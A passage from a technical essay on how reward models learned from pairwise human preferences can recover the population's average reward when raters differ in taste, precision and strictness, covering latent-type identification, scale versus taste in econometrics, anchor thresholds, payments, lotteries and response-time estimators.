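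If the developer knows every rater's type, they can recover the average reward difference exactly. Suppose the types are equally common and a panel contains one rater of each. The probability that all of them choose A, divided by the probability that all choose B, is the product of their individual odds, so the logarithm of this ratio is the sum of their reward differences. The developer can fit a Bradley-Terry model to only the comparisons on which the panel is unanimous, then divide the fitted reward differences by the number of types to get the average. For the 70/30 population, a panel of seven majority raters and three minority raters has unanimous log odds of 7 − 12 = −5, ten times the average of −0.5. But such a panel is unanimous in only about one in 10,000 comparisons.

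*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that with more than three types of rater, any loss function that trains the policy directly and converges to the right policy must ignore every comparison on which the panel disagrees. The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and answers only through the policy's probabilities. In a test on Llama-3-8B with three artificial types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent. The researchers got those labels by resampling the three types' choices for each pair until they agreed, which would be expensive with real people. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results uses all the data.

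### Sorting raters into types

Usually the developer doesn't know the types, but linked answers can reveal them if there are only a few. Return to the 70/30 population and suppose the analyst knows that it contains two types. Their win probabilities are the two roots of an equation p² = bp − c. Averaging this equation over raters, and then averaging it again after multiplying by p, gives

E[p²] = b·E[p] − c and E[p³] = b·E[p²] − c·E[p].

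Three answers per rater give the three moments, 0.5171, 0.3742 and 0.2735. Solving for b and c gives b = 0.749 and c = 0.013, so the roots are 0.731 and 0.018. These are the win probabilities for reward differences of 1 and −4, and the mean of 0.5171 then fixes the shares of the two types at 70 and 30 per cent. Assuming two types makes the terms of the series beyond the third unnecessary.

Each rater can also answer different questions. Let w be the share of raters of the first type, and let δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ be the differences between the two types' win probabilities on three comparisons. If a rater's answers are independent given the rater's type, the covariance between the first two answers is w(1 − w)δ₁δ₂, and the other two pairs have the same form. The joint central moment of all three answers is w(1 − w)(1 − 2w)δ₁δ₂δ₃. The three covariances and this moment determine w and the three differences,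 apart from which type we call the first.

In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) prove the general result using Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables. For r types, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 two-way choices are enough, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Two types need three choices by this formula, three or four types need five, and five to eight types need seven. Two choices are too few even for two types, since they yield three independent frequencies for five unknowns. Having more frequencies than unknowns is not always enough. With four choices and three types there are 15 frequencies and 14 unknowns, yet Allman and colleagues cite a proof that infinitely many populations fit the same data.

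The theorem holds "generically", meaning that the exceptions have zero volume among all possible populations. One exception occurs when two types answer a question with the same probability, because that question doesn't help separate them. Populations close to an exception are still identified but take a lot of data to estimate. Converting probabilities into rewards makes estimation harder still. If sampling error changed the minority's estimated win probability from 0.018 to 0.008, its estimated reward difference would fall from −4 to −4.8 and the average from −0.5 to −0.75.

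The number of types must also be known in advance. A population of at most two types can fit any three moments of p, so three repeats of one comparison can never show that there is a third type. More answers can show that the assumed number is too small, but no fixed number is correct if tastes vary continuously.

If raters belong to known groups, two answers from each rater can be enough where three would otherwise be needed. In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami (2026) study annotators who label items as positive or negative with unknown error rates. They show that two annotators are enough if the items fall into two groups with different shares of true positives and each annotator's error rates are the same in both groups. The same mathematics applies if we replace items with raters and annotators with questions. Two answers per rater would then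 identify two types of rater, provided that, for example, the proportions of the types differ between two countries and each type answers the same way in both.

### Rater effects that cancel out

Some differences between raters drop out of the data without anyone having to estimate them. Suppose some raters tend to pick whichever answer comes first on the screen. Let α be the strength of this habit, which varies from rater to rater, and let x be how much longer the first answer is. If everyone gives length the same weight β, the log odds of choosing the first answer are βx + α. Now take two comparisons by one rater, with length differences x₁ and x₂. The probability of choosing the first answer only in the first comparison, divided by the probability of doing so only in the second, is

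e^(βx₁ + α)/e^(βx₂ + α) = e^(β(x₁ − x₂)).

The habit cancels whatever its distribution, even if it is correlated with the kinds of answers the rater sees. This method is called conditional logit. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Laage (2021), in *Identification and Estimation of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Logit Models*, trace it to work by Rasch in 1961 and Andersen in 1970, and also cite Gary Chamberlain's 1980 paper. The method requires raters whose comparisons differ in x, and raters who always choose the first answer provide no information.

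Conditional logit cannot remove differences between raters in β itself. Suppose the raters in the 70/30 population, with weights of 1 and −4 on length, have no position habit, and each judges one pair whose lengths differ by 1 and one pair of equal length. They choose at random in the equal-length pair, so conditional logit estimates the weight on length as ln(0.517/0.483) = 0.069, the same misleading answer as the usual fit.

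The method also does not recover the average of the effects it removes. This matters if every comparison is between the same two models and α is a rater's general preference for the first. T answers per rater give only limited information about α. Davezies and colleagues show that this information is still enough to put narrow bounds on the average effect of a feature on choice probabilities. If the feature changes a rater's log odds by at most ln 2 between comparisons, their bound on the width of the range of possible average effects shrinks fourfold with each further answer. But the average of α has no such bounds when rewards are unlimited, because a rater who picks the same model every time may like it slightly more or vastly more than the other.

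### Memory, changing states and scarce data

All these results assume that a rater's answers are independent given the rater's type. But a rater who remembers the earlier choice may repeat it to be consistent. Suppose everyone favors A by 0.069, and at the second comparison 43 per cent of raters recall their first answer and give it again. Then 71 per cent of raters give the same answer twice, and the data look exactly like those from the 70/30 population.

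Asking each rater the same question three times allows a partial test of whether raters have stable tastes and no memory. If they do, the order of their answers doesn't matter, so AAB and ABA are equally common, at 10 per cent each in the 70/30 population. If raters instead copy their previous answer 43 per cent of the time, AAB stays at about 10 per cent but ABA falls to 4 per cent. The test misses raters who click at random the first time and then always repeat that answer, because their answers look like those of raters with firm convictions.

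Economists have the same problem telling whether shoppers buy a brand again because they prefer it or because they bought it last time. *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) shows that in a logit model, the frequencies of different purchase histories identify the average effect of the last choice on the next one, even though short histories do not identify the distribution of tastes. A developer could use this result to measure how much a rater's last answer affects the next one on average, but not to find the average reward.

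Showing a rater different pairs reduces the role of memory, but the rater's choices can still be dependent. If two pairs share an answer that the rater has misread, the same error affects both choices, and the analysis may count raters who misread it as a separate type.

Leaving time between repeats also weakens memory, but it gives passing states more time to change. Ann favors the long answer when rested and the short one when tired. If she stays in one state throughout each run of repeats, the runs reveal both reward differences and therefore their mean of 1. If her state changes at random between answers, the repeats show only a single win probability, which implies a difference of 0.45. Allman and colleagues show that the data can identify r changing hidden states, given 2r − 1 consecutive answers, but only if the changes follow a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on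 the current one.

Ordinary preference data rarely contain enough linked answers for this. Aiyer and Shao cite an Arena data set from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of 2.7 each. That average is below the three answers needed for two types, and a user's votes usually concern different prompts, so few users share the same set of questions. Pooling their votes requires a model that links rewards across prompts, such as one with common features and personal weights. Otherwise the developer has to give many raters the same short set of comparisons.

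## Strength of preference and precision of the rater

Asking each rater to compare every pair of answers an unlimited number of times would reveal the probability that the rater chooses one answer over the other. For a rater with precision λ and reward difference d between the two answers, this probability is σ(λd), so it determines the product λd but not λ or d separately. In the 70/30 population, the product is 1 for the majority and −4 for the minority. The average reward difference therefore depends on the raters' relative precision, as in the earlier case where the minority was four times as precise. The table keeps the majority's precision at 1 and varies the minority's.

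| Minority's precision | Minority's reward difference | Average reward, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −8 | −1.7 |
| 1 | −4 | −0.5 |
| 1.7 | −2.3 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.4 |

A has the higher average if the minority are more than 1.7 times as precise as the majority, but this ratio cannot be identified from repeated answers, however many there are.

Precision matters less in two cases. If all raters prefer the same answer, that answer has the higher average whatever their precisions. Precision also cancels out when comparing how much one rater values different qualities, such as accuracy and length.

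Another problem with the usual assumption of equal precision, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), is that it treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise, even when the departure comes from a systematic bias.

### Scale and taste in econometrics

Economists call precision "scale". Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere pointed out in 1993 that logit coefficients are tastes multiplied by scale, so two data sets can yield different coefficients even if the people in both have the same tastes. The two sets of coefficients are then proportional, which an analyst can test.

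Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, examine the same problem between individuals. In the notation used here, a person's utility for an option with features ψ is α·ψ + ε/λ, where α is the person's tastes and ε is noise of a standard size. Multiplying by λ gives (λα)·ψ + ε, so choices reveal only the product λα. Hess and Train define a low λ to mean that factors outside the model strongly influence choices. A rater with low precision may therefore be choosing carefully. For example, someone who consistently picks the funnier answer would appear erratic under a reward model with no feature for humour.

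Differences in precision make all of a person's weights larger or smaller together, which creates correlations between the weights. Tastes can too. In an example from Hess and Train, people choose between efficient appliances that come with rebates or loans. Those who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap loans, which makes the correlation between the two weights positive. But people who dislike borrowing prefer rebates, which lowers the correlation, and differences in precision raise it again. An analyst who estimates a correlation of 0.3 cannot tell from the choices how much each of the three causes contributes.

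Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010) tried to separate scale from taste in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*. Some researchers had argued that much of the apparent variation in tastes is a pure scale effect, and the new model included both sources of variation. Hess and Train object that its usual form uses a single scale parameter in place of the correlations between weights, of which an unrestricted model with ten features has 45. That parameter absorbs whatever correlation exists, so a statistically significant estimate doesn't show that people differ in precision.

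The analyst can also allow tastes to be correlated, but then only the assumed shapes of the distributions separate taste from scale. Suppose λ and a taste weight are independent and both lognormal. Their product is also lognormal, and the variance of its logarithm is the sum of the variances of their logarithms. A total of 0.8 could be 0.5 from λ and 0.3 from taste, or 0.2 and 0.6. If the analyst assumes that taste is normal instead, the estimate of scale includes any variation that looks more lognormal than normal. Hess and Rose warned in 2012 that scale and taste cannot be separated in this way, and a 2025 course by the Choice Modelling Academy still teaches that models can allow for differences in scale but cannot separate them from differences in taste.

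### One reward, many precisions

If raters have the same tastes, their precision can be identified up to a common factor. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe logit models that use this assumption to estimate a separate error variance for each group. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same assumption to individual crowdworkers. Each item has one reward r for everyone, and worker i, whose precision is λᵢ, prefers item w to item l with probability σ(λᵢ(r_w − r_l)). A precision of 1 describes an ideal annotator, 0 a spammer who clicks at random, and −1 an adversary who reliably picks the worse item.

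Shejole and colleagues fix the level and the common factor by centring the rewards on zero and setting their root mean square to 1. Suppose one worker's log odds are 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, and another's are both 0.5. The normalised rewards are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the workers' precisions are 0.82 and 0.41. This normalisation only chooses a unit. The substantive assumption is that both workers have the same rewards, since the first might instead be equally precise and care twice as much.

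When tastes differ, the assumption can lead a model built to catch spammers to classify people with an unusual taste as adversaries. If we fit the model to the 70/30 population without limits on precision, the normalised rewards are 1 for A and −1 for B. The majority's precision is 0.5 and the minority's is −2, so the minority appear to know that A is better and choose B to mislead. Reversing the signs of all the rewards and precisions fits equally well, but makes B the better answer and the majority the adversaries. Requiring most raters to have positive precision selects the first solution, while requiring the mean precision to be positive selects the second.

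With three or more answers, linked data provide a partial test of whether raters share a reward. If they do, their log odds must be proportional. A rater with log odds of 1 for A over B and −1 for B over C can't share a reward with someone whose log odds for the same pairs are 1 and 1. But proportional log odds would not show whether the raters differ in precision or in strength of preference.

Many platforms measure raters' competence with questions whose correct answers they already know. Suppose the majority answer such a question correctly 73 per cent of the time and the minority 98 per cent. If the correct answer is better by the same amount for everyone, the minority are four times as precise, and the average in the main example is 0.4. This calculation also assumes that raters are as precise on questions of taste as on factual questions, but a rater may well be precise about code and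 erratic about poetry. Liu and colleagues' statistical overview of RLHF criticises models that give each annotator a single precision for all contexts.

Precision can also depend on recorded facts about the rater. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) write it as a known function of the rater's context plus an estimated one. If precision is 1 for novices and 1 + γ for experts, and their log odds on a pair are 1 and 3, then the shared reward difference is 1 and γ is 2. The known part fixes the unit, provided that the estimated part can't reproduce it. If the estimated part also contained a constant, the novices' precision would no longer be fixed at 1 and the scale would be ambiguous again. The context can include gender and age, and Liu, Lu and Sun interpret a negative precision as non-expert or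 adversarial behaviour, so a demographic group with different values could receive a low or negative "rationality" score.

### Noise that varies by prompt

Some prompts are harder to judge than others, such as when the request is unclear. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each prompt its own noise scale q, so the log odds of a choice are d/q, where d is the difference in reward between the two answers. A difference of 2 on a prompt with q = 2 therefore produces the same choices as a difference of 1 on a prompt with q = 1, and the usual fit returns a difference of 1 for both prompts. With γ = 1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the true rewards imply odds of 7.4 to 1 for the better answer on the prompt with q = 2, and the fitted rewards imply 2.7 to 1.

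Preference strength could help if it came in known units. Suppose we knew that the log odds that A is better than B are 1, and that the log odds that A is better by at least 1 unit of reward are 0.5. In the model, these log odds are d/q and (d − 1)/q. Their difference is 1/q = 0.5, so q is 2 and d is 2.

Khorasani and colleagues prove when such margins identify q. The margins fail to identify q if we can assign each answer a number such that every margin equals the difference between the two answers' numbers. For example, margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C fail, because the numbers 2, 1 and 0 reproduce them. If the margin for A over C were 3 instead, the margins would identify q. A single comparison never identifies q, and most prompts in Khorasani and colleagues' training data have only one pair of answers.

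Real labels also don't give these log odds. Raters mark a preference as slight or strong, for example, and the researchers decide how many units each label stands for. They therefore fit one function that predicts q from features of the prompt, and acknowledge that it may reflect errors in their auxiliary models as well as noise in the labels. On one panel of 400 prompts, their best method won 68 per cent of comparisons with ordinary DPO, as judged by a reward model. That method also added margins and corrected for length, so the result doesn't show that its noise scales were accurate.

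### Two quality thresholds

Gaussian reward models, such as the normal version of distributional preference learning, give each answer a mean reward m and a spread s. Answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability

Φ((m₁ − m₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)).

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that choices do not determine the level or scale of these rewards. Both can differ between prompts unless the model links the prompts. When a prompt has only two answers, one probability cannot also determine both spreads.

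Their remedy is to add two anchor labels for each answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a lower threshold t₁ and a higher threshold t₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of judgements above each threshold. In the Gaussian model qₖ = Φ((m − tₖ)/s), so if zₖ = Φ⁻¹(qₖ), then

m − t₁ = s·z₁ and m − t₂ = s·z₂.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and m = t₁ + s·z₁.

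Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". For answer A, 84.1 per cent of judgements are above the first threshold and 50 per cent are above the second, so z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, which gives a mean m = 1 and a spread s = 1. For answer B, the shares are 69.1 and 59.9 per cent, so z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 0.25, which gives m = 2 and s = 4. B's mean is higher by 1, although raters judge it acceptable less often. In a direct comparison, B wins 59.6 per cent of the time. A model that set both spreads to 1 would infer from that share a difference in means of only 0.34.

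The formula relies on the normal distribution. Suppose everyone's reward for B is 0, while A's reward is 1 for 70 per cent of raters and −4 for the rest, and each judgement has standard normal noise. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, then 68.4 per cent of judgements place A above the lower one and 35 per cent place it above the upper one. The formula then gives A a mean of 0.11 and B a mean of 0, although A's true average is −0.5. Neither threshold is low enough to show how much the minority dislike A. A finer scale would reduce this error, because each added threshold reveals another point of the distribution.

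### Whether raters share the thresholds

A single threshold fixes the level of reward but not its unit, because multiplying the spread and every distance from the threshold by the same factor doesn't change the choices or labels. Thumbs-up ratings are single-threshold labels. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, combine them with comparisons to find the best few items in a large pool. Ratings quickly separate good items from bad ones, and comparisons then order the close contenders. Goldberger and Rudi point out that ratings, unlike comparisons, contain information about the average quality of all items, but that learning this average doesn't help to choose the best ones. It also doesn't help to train a single policy for the average reward, because that training uses only reward differences within a prompt.

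Goldberger and Rudi also warn that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators. If raters differ only in strictness, and strictness is normally distributed and unrelated to the answers they see, two thresholds still give the correct mean, but the estimated spread is too large. If the true spread and the standard deviation of strictness are both 1, the estimated spread is 1.41. If stricter raters see different answers from lenient ones, the means are wrong too.

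It is more serious if raters place the thresholds different distances apart. If one rater's rewards, noise and thresholds are all measured from the lower threshold and multiplied by four, that rater's choices and labels stay the same. The same answers could therefore come from a minority rater in the 70/30 population who favors B by 1, with thresholds 1 apart, or from one who favors B by 4, with thresholds 4 apart and four times the noise. Using two thresholds thus replaces the assumption that raters are equally precise with the assumption that the step from "acceptable" to "good" is the same size for everyone. That may be easier to defend if the labels have detailed definitions, but it is still a comparison between people that their answers can't verify.

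### Anchor labels from another model

Fang and colleagues generated their anchor labels with models instead of collecting them from people. They scored each answer with either the reward model Skywork or a DeepSeek language model used as a judge, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. In their proof, however, the labels and the choices come from the same distribution of rewards. An external model gives each answer one score, which contains no direct information about how much people disagree. The fitted spread may then measure how hard that score is to predict, and the unit of reward comes from the external model. If developers trained that model on choices with a fixed noise scale, its scores also mix strength of preference with precision of the rater.

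The experiments can't separate identification from the transfer of a stronger model's judgements. A small Llama model trained on the MultiPref data set with anchors from Skywork scored 67.0 per cent on the benchmark RewardBench, against 48.1 per cent for a Gaussian model without anchors. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, both scored 56.8 per cent. Skywork alone scores 93.1 per cent on RewardBench, so its labels, which none of the baselines received, could have improved the model even if they didn't help identify the spread. A simulation gives better evidence, because its anchor labels, unlike Skywork's, came from the same rewards as the choices, and the method recovered both the means and the spreads.

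### Money and lotteries as yardsticks

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements that nearly every rater would choose, correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice. A Bradley-Terry fit gives both about the same reward difference. Asking raters to value each correction in money could show that the second matters more.

Suppose a rater can have answer A for a price p or answer B for nothing. If a dollar is worth κ to the rater, the log odds of choosing A are λ(d − κp). These are zero at p = d/κ, whatever λ is, so the rater chooses each answer half the time at that price. Prices can therefore distinguish two accounts of the minority in the 70/30 example that repeated comparisons cannot. If κ is 1 for everyone, minority raters who favor B by 1 with high precision become indifferent when B costs one dollar more than A,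 while those who favor it by 4 with ordinary precision become indifferent when it costs four dollars more.

The remaining assumptions are that a dollar is worth the same to everyone and that utility is linear in the payment. The first fails if a poor student and a rich one offer the same amount for an answer that matters far more to the poor one. Economists often estimate willingness to pay directly from choices, and Hess and Train correct the belief that such models are free of scale. The ratio of a taste to the price weight does not depend on scale, but the price weight itself, λκ, still mixes precision with the value of money.

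Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would hypothetically pay for the better answer, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. In one test, labelers also chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on stated payments selected the model that the labeler preferred in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary DPO. This is good evidence that people can report which of their own preferences are stronger, but it doesn't test whether the strength of preferences can be compared between people.

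Before pooling the data, their method removes the common unit by dividing each labeler's payments by that labeler's standard deviation. They justify this on the grounds that multiplying a reward by a constant changes nothing, but their theorem covers only the developer's preference and doesn't allow a different constant for each of several people. If one labeler's payments typically vary by five dollars and another's by one, the division gives both equal influence. That is appropriate if the first is merely freer with hypothetical money, but not if the first cares more. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes a weaker assumption, that signals of strength are comparable only within a group, such as one annotator's answers, so it needs no unit that all annotators share.

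Whitfill and Slocum suggest lotteries as another way to measure strength of preference. A researcher could choose two reference answers, one useless and one perfect. Each rater would then choose between getting answer A for certain and a gamble that gives the perfect answer with probability p and the useless one otherwise. As in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, the value of p that makes the two options equally good for the rater is A's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. At that value, the rater chooses each option half the time, so this measure, like the one based on prices, doesn't depend on the rater's precision.

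The lottery scale gives the gap between the two reference answers a value of 1 for everyone, even if the gap matters more to some people than to others. When the question is how to pay for college, a perfect answer may save a high-income customer an hour, but it may determine whether a low-income student can afford college at all.

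## Response time as a measure of strength

Prices and lotteries require extra questions, but a developer can time every answer without extra work for the rater. People tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference. If votes for B come quickly and votes for A slowly, B's supporters may care more, which a developer could not learn from the votes alone.

### Evidence that builds up to a choice

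The drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced to psychology in 1978, describes both a choice and its timing. A rater who compares A with B accumulates evidence, starting from zero. In each unit of time, the evidence rises on average by v, the rater's reward for A minus the reward for B, and fluctuates at random with a variance of 1. The rater chooses A if the evidence reaches a boundary b first, and B if it reaches −b first. A rater with a higher boundary needs more evidence to choose.

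Let W be the evidence and P the probability that the rater chooses A. The mean of e^(−2vW) stays at 1 throughout, because the fluctuations raise it exactly as much as the drift lowers it. At the moment of choice W is either b or −b, so

P·e^(−2bv) + (1 − P)·e^(2bv) = 1, which gives P = σ(2bv).

As *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes, the model therefore reduces to a logit if we ignore the times. The mean time T follows from the final evidence, which averages v·E[T] because of the drift and b·P − b·(1 − P) = b·tanh(bv) because of the boundaries. Hence

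E[T] = (b/v)·tanh(bv),

or b² when v is zero.

If b is 1/2, the win probability is σ(v), as in the earlier examples. In the 70/30 population, the majority, who favor A by 1, take 0.23 units of time on average, and the minority, who favor B by 4, take 0.12, so the overall mean is 0.20. In the look-alike population, where everyone favors A by 0.069, the mean is 0.25. The mean times differ even though A wins 51.7 per cent of choices in both populations.

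The simplest way to combine choices and response times is to code a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, divide the mean choice by the mean time, and multiply by b. For a single rater this gives b·tanh(bv)/E[T] = v. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* combines labels and times from several annotators of each type, assuming that annotators of the same type share one reward and that everyone's boundary is 1/2. But when different types are pooled, the estimate can again favor the wrong option. In the 70/30 population it is 0.09 in favor of A, while the true average is 0.5 in favor of B, because the method weights raters by how long they take and so gives hesitant raters more influence.

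### The average from one timed answer each

Echenique and colleagues instead weight each answer by a function of its response time. In their model, a given rater is as likely to choose A after a short deliberation as after a long one. But in a mixed population, fast answers come disproportionately from raters with strong preferences. The second column below shows how this affects the 70/30 population. In the look-alike, A's share would be 51.7 per cent at every response time.

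| Time of answer | Share choosing A | Weight of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38% | 8.0 |
| 0.10 | 44% | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 71% | 0.008 |

The weights in the last column follow from a requirement that the weighted choice average exactly v for every possible v. A rater's choice averages tanh(bv), so the weight must average v/tanh(bv). The distribution of times is known for every v, and only one smooth function of time satisfies this condition. At short times it is close to (b²/t − 1)/b. With b = 1/2 the weight averages 2.16 for the majority and 4.15 for the minority. Multiplying by their average choices, 0.46 and −0.96, gives 1 and −4, so the mean over the population is −0.5. One anonymous answer from each rater is then enough to identify the average reward difference, without any assumption about the distribution of tastes beyond a limit on how strong they can be.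 (Normally distributed tastes, which have no such limit, are also allowed.)

The developer must first learn b, which Echenique and colleagues estimate from the fastest responses. Over very short times random fluctuations matter far more than drift, so how rare very fast answers are depends mainly on the distance to the boundary. Let L(λ) be the mean of e^(−λT). When λ is large, slow answers contribute almost nothing to this mean. As λ grows, −ln L(λ)/√(2λ) approaches b whatever the mix of tastes, but slowly. A better estimate uses two values of λ, so that the largest error cancels:

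b ≈ (ln L(λ) − ln L(4λ))/√(2λ).

With a million answers, the rule that Echenique and colleagues use sets λ at about 50. In the 70/30 population, the first formula then gives 0.39 and the second gives 0.49, which is close to the true value of 0.5.

The method also works for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The developer treats each weighted choice as a noisy measurement of that rater's reward difference and regresses these measurements on the feature differences. The coefficients converge to the raters' mean weights if tastes are independent of the pairs shown and the feature differences vary in every direction. Unlike the method based on choices alone, this one does not need near ties.

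### Tests on simulated and real choices

Echenique and colleagues first simulated raters who follow the drift-diffusion model with a common boundary of 1.25. As the sample grew, the error of their estimator kept shrinking, while the error of the usual fit levelled off. Their estimator was only slightly less accurate when it had to estimate the boundary than when the boundary was known. The simulated populations were fairly easy, though. In one, reward differences were spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75, with an average of 0.25. With unlimited data, the usual fit would return 0.22, which underestimates the average but has the right sign.

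The real data came from an experiment in which people chose between a smaller sum of money today and $10 after a delay of between one day and a year. Echenique and colleagues pooled 13,793 choices by 98 participants and drew anonymous samples from them. The target was the mean of the participants' own weights on money and delay. With 5,000 choices, the direction estimated with response times was about 4 degrees from the target, compared with 6 to 7 degrees for the usual fit. Each participant's weights came from a separate Bradley-Terry fit to their choices, so the target counts more precise participants more heavily. The experiment therefore tests whether response times help predict an average of choice-based weights, not whether strength of preference is comparable between people.

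Perceptual tasks allow a more direct test because the researcher knows the true difference between the options. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The gap between the bars ranged from −3 to 3. Xing measured information in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. Mean response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps.

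Response times contain information about strength that single choices lack, but only a little per answer. The same data cast doubt on the assumption that everyone shares a common boundary. The effect of a one-step gap on the log odds of choice ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. They all saw the same gaps, so this sixfold range must come from differences in caution, eyesight or effort. In a preference task, where nobody knows the true gap, similar differences could be mistaken for differences in how much people care. Xing also cautions that the task was perceptual and that difficulty itself affects response time.

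### What follows if only the order of times matters

In *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021), a rater's choice and response time both depend on the reward difference at that moment, and a larger difference always produces a faster answer. The analyst doesn't need to know how much faster, or to assume drift, boundaries or a logistic curve. If A is never behind B in a running tally of votes, counted from fastest to slowest, then A's average reward is at least as high as B's.

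To see why, let V be a rater's reward difference in favor of A. Its average is

E[V] = ∫₀^∞ [P(V > u) − P(V < −u)] du.

Raters with V above u are those who chose A before some time that depends on u, and raters with V below −u are those who chose B before that time. The bracket is therefore A's lead in the tally at that time. If A's lead is never negative, the average cannot be negative either.

The tally must also favor A at the end, so this criterion can confirm the majority or leave the question open, but it can never show that the majority is wrong. In the 70/30 population, B leads among the fastest answers and A leads overall. A therefore correctly fails the criterion, but this doesn't show that B is better. The same happens in an example that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use to show how majorities can mislead. People with varying attitudes to risk choose between 1 unit of money for certain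 and a 5 per cent chance of 20 units. The safe option wins 60 per cent of choices, although the gamble has a slightly higher average utility. The strongest preferences are for the gamble, so it leads among the fastest answers even though the safe option leads overall.

If tastes are symmetric around their average, the majority is right even without response times, but the times can also show which of two options has the higher average reward when nobody has compared them. Suppose C beats both A and B 60 per cent of the time. Against A, symmetry implies that 40 per cent of raters favor C by more than twice the average difference, the same share as favor A. These are the fastest two thirds of those who chose C, so the time by which two thirds of C's votes have come in depends only on the average difference between C and A. If that time is longer against A than against B, then C's lead over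 A is smaller, and A has a higher average reward than B. Comparing mean or median times would not be reliable. *Time is knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2026) generalises this approach and characterises which properties of a hidden variable, such as willingness to pay or happiness, can be detected from response times.

### Raters with different boundaries

The weighted estimator requires all raters to share one boundary, but people with more at stake may well deliberate longer. Suppose the minority in the 70/30 population still favor B by 4 but have a boundary of 2, while the majority's is 1/2. The minority now choose B almost every time and take 0.5 units of time on average, longer than the majority. Echenique and colleagues prove that their boundary estimate converges to the lowest boundary in the population, here 1/2. The minority's slow answers therefore get weights close to zero,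 and the estimated average is about 0.7 in favor of A, although the true average is 0.5 in favor of B.

They reply that the error is small if boundaries lie in a narrow range, and that a developer can estimate a separate boundary for each recorded group, such as each type of task or annotation interface. Separate estimates help only if people within a group are about equally cautious, and they don't verify the unit of reward. If we multiply a rater's reward difference, boundary and random fluctuations by the same factor, neither the choices nor the times change. A minority rater who favors B by 4 therefore produces the same pattern of choices and times as one who favors it by 1, with a boundary of 1/8 and fluctuations a quarter as large. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues make a similar assumption about how strength affects speed, and they acknowledge that it has the same role as comparable units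 of utility in utilitarian theory.

*ResponseRank* compares response times only within groups of answers. In simulations where annotators differed in speed, it matched the usual fit using 61 to 83 per cent as much data. But when a group contains only one answer, the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so it cannot recover the average from anonymous single comparisons.

### Reading, distraction and careless clicks

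In the perceptual task, people decided within seconds, but a rater who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read two answers of 300 words each. Even a short delay distorts the boundary estimate, because it eliminates the very fast responses that the estimate depends on. In the 70/30 population with λ = 50, adding 0.1 to every response time raises the estimate from 0.49 to 1.99.

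Echenique and colleagues use three values of λ to estimate a constant delay along with the boundary, then subtract the delay from every response time. They leave random delays to future work, but reading time varies with the texts and the rater. They also suggest adding a feature to the reward model for the difficulty of long answers. Such a feature can capture a tendency to favor or reject long answers, but it doesn't remove the time spent reading both answers from the response time. A developer could instead start the clock when the rater finishes reading, if the interface can detect that moment and the rater hasn't already decided.

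Distraction does less harm if it is random. An answer delayed by a phone call gets a weight near zero, so if this happens to a fifth of all answers, the estimated average shrinks by about a fifth and keeps its sign. The boundary estimate hardly changes, because both values of L shrink by the same proportion. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if tastes are symmetric and can take any value, their criterion still finds the right order when the times contain independent random noise. Neither result covers distractions that are more common among raters with particular tastes.

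Careless clicks are a bigger problem for the weighted estimator. With b = 1/2, an answer after 0.01 units of time has a weight of 48. If hasty raters click at random, their votes cancel on average, but if they usually click the first answer, they can dominate the result. Their speed also distorts the boundary estimate, because even a small group with a boundary of 0.1 would eventually pull the estimate down to 0.1. The weights of nearly all careful answers would then fall to almost zero.

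Raters who know that faster answers count more have a reason to hurry. In the table above, an answer at 0.05 counts about 26 times as much as one at 0.25, so someone who wants more influence can decide in advance and click quickly. Payment per comparison also rewards speed, whatever the rater's preferences. Echenique and colleagues do not model either incentive. A developer could record times without telling raters how they affect the reward, but raters might still work out the rule, and keeping it secret raises a question of consent.

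## Overlooked differences and mistaken beliefs

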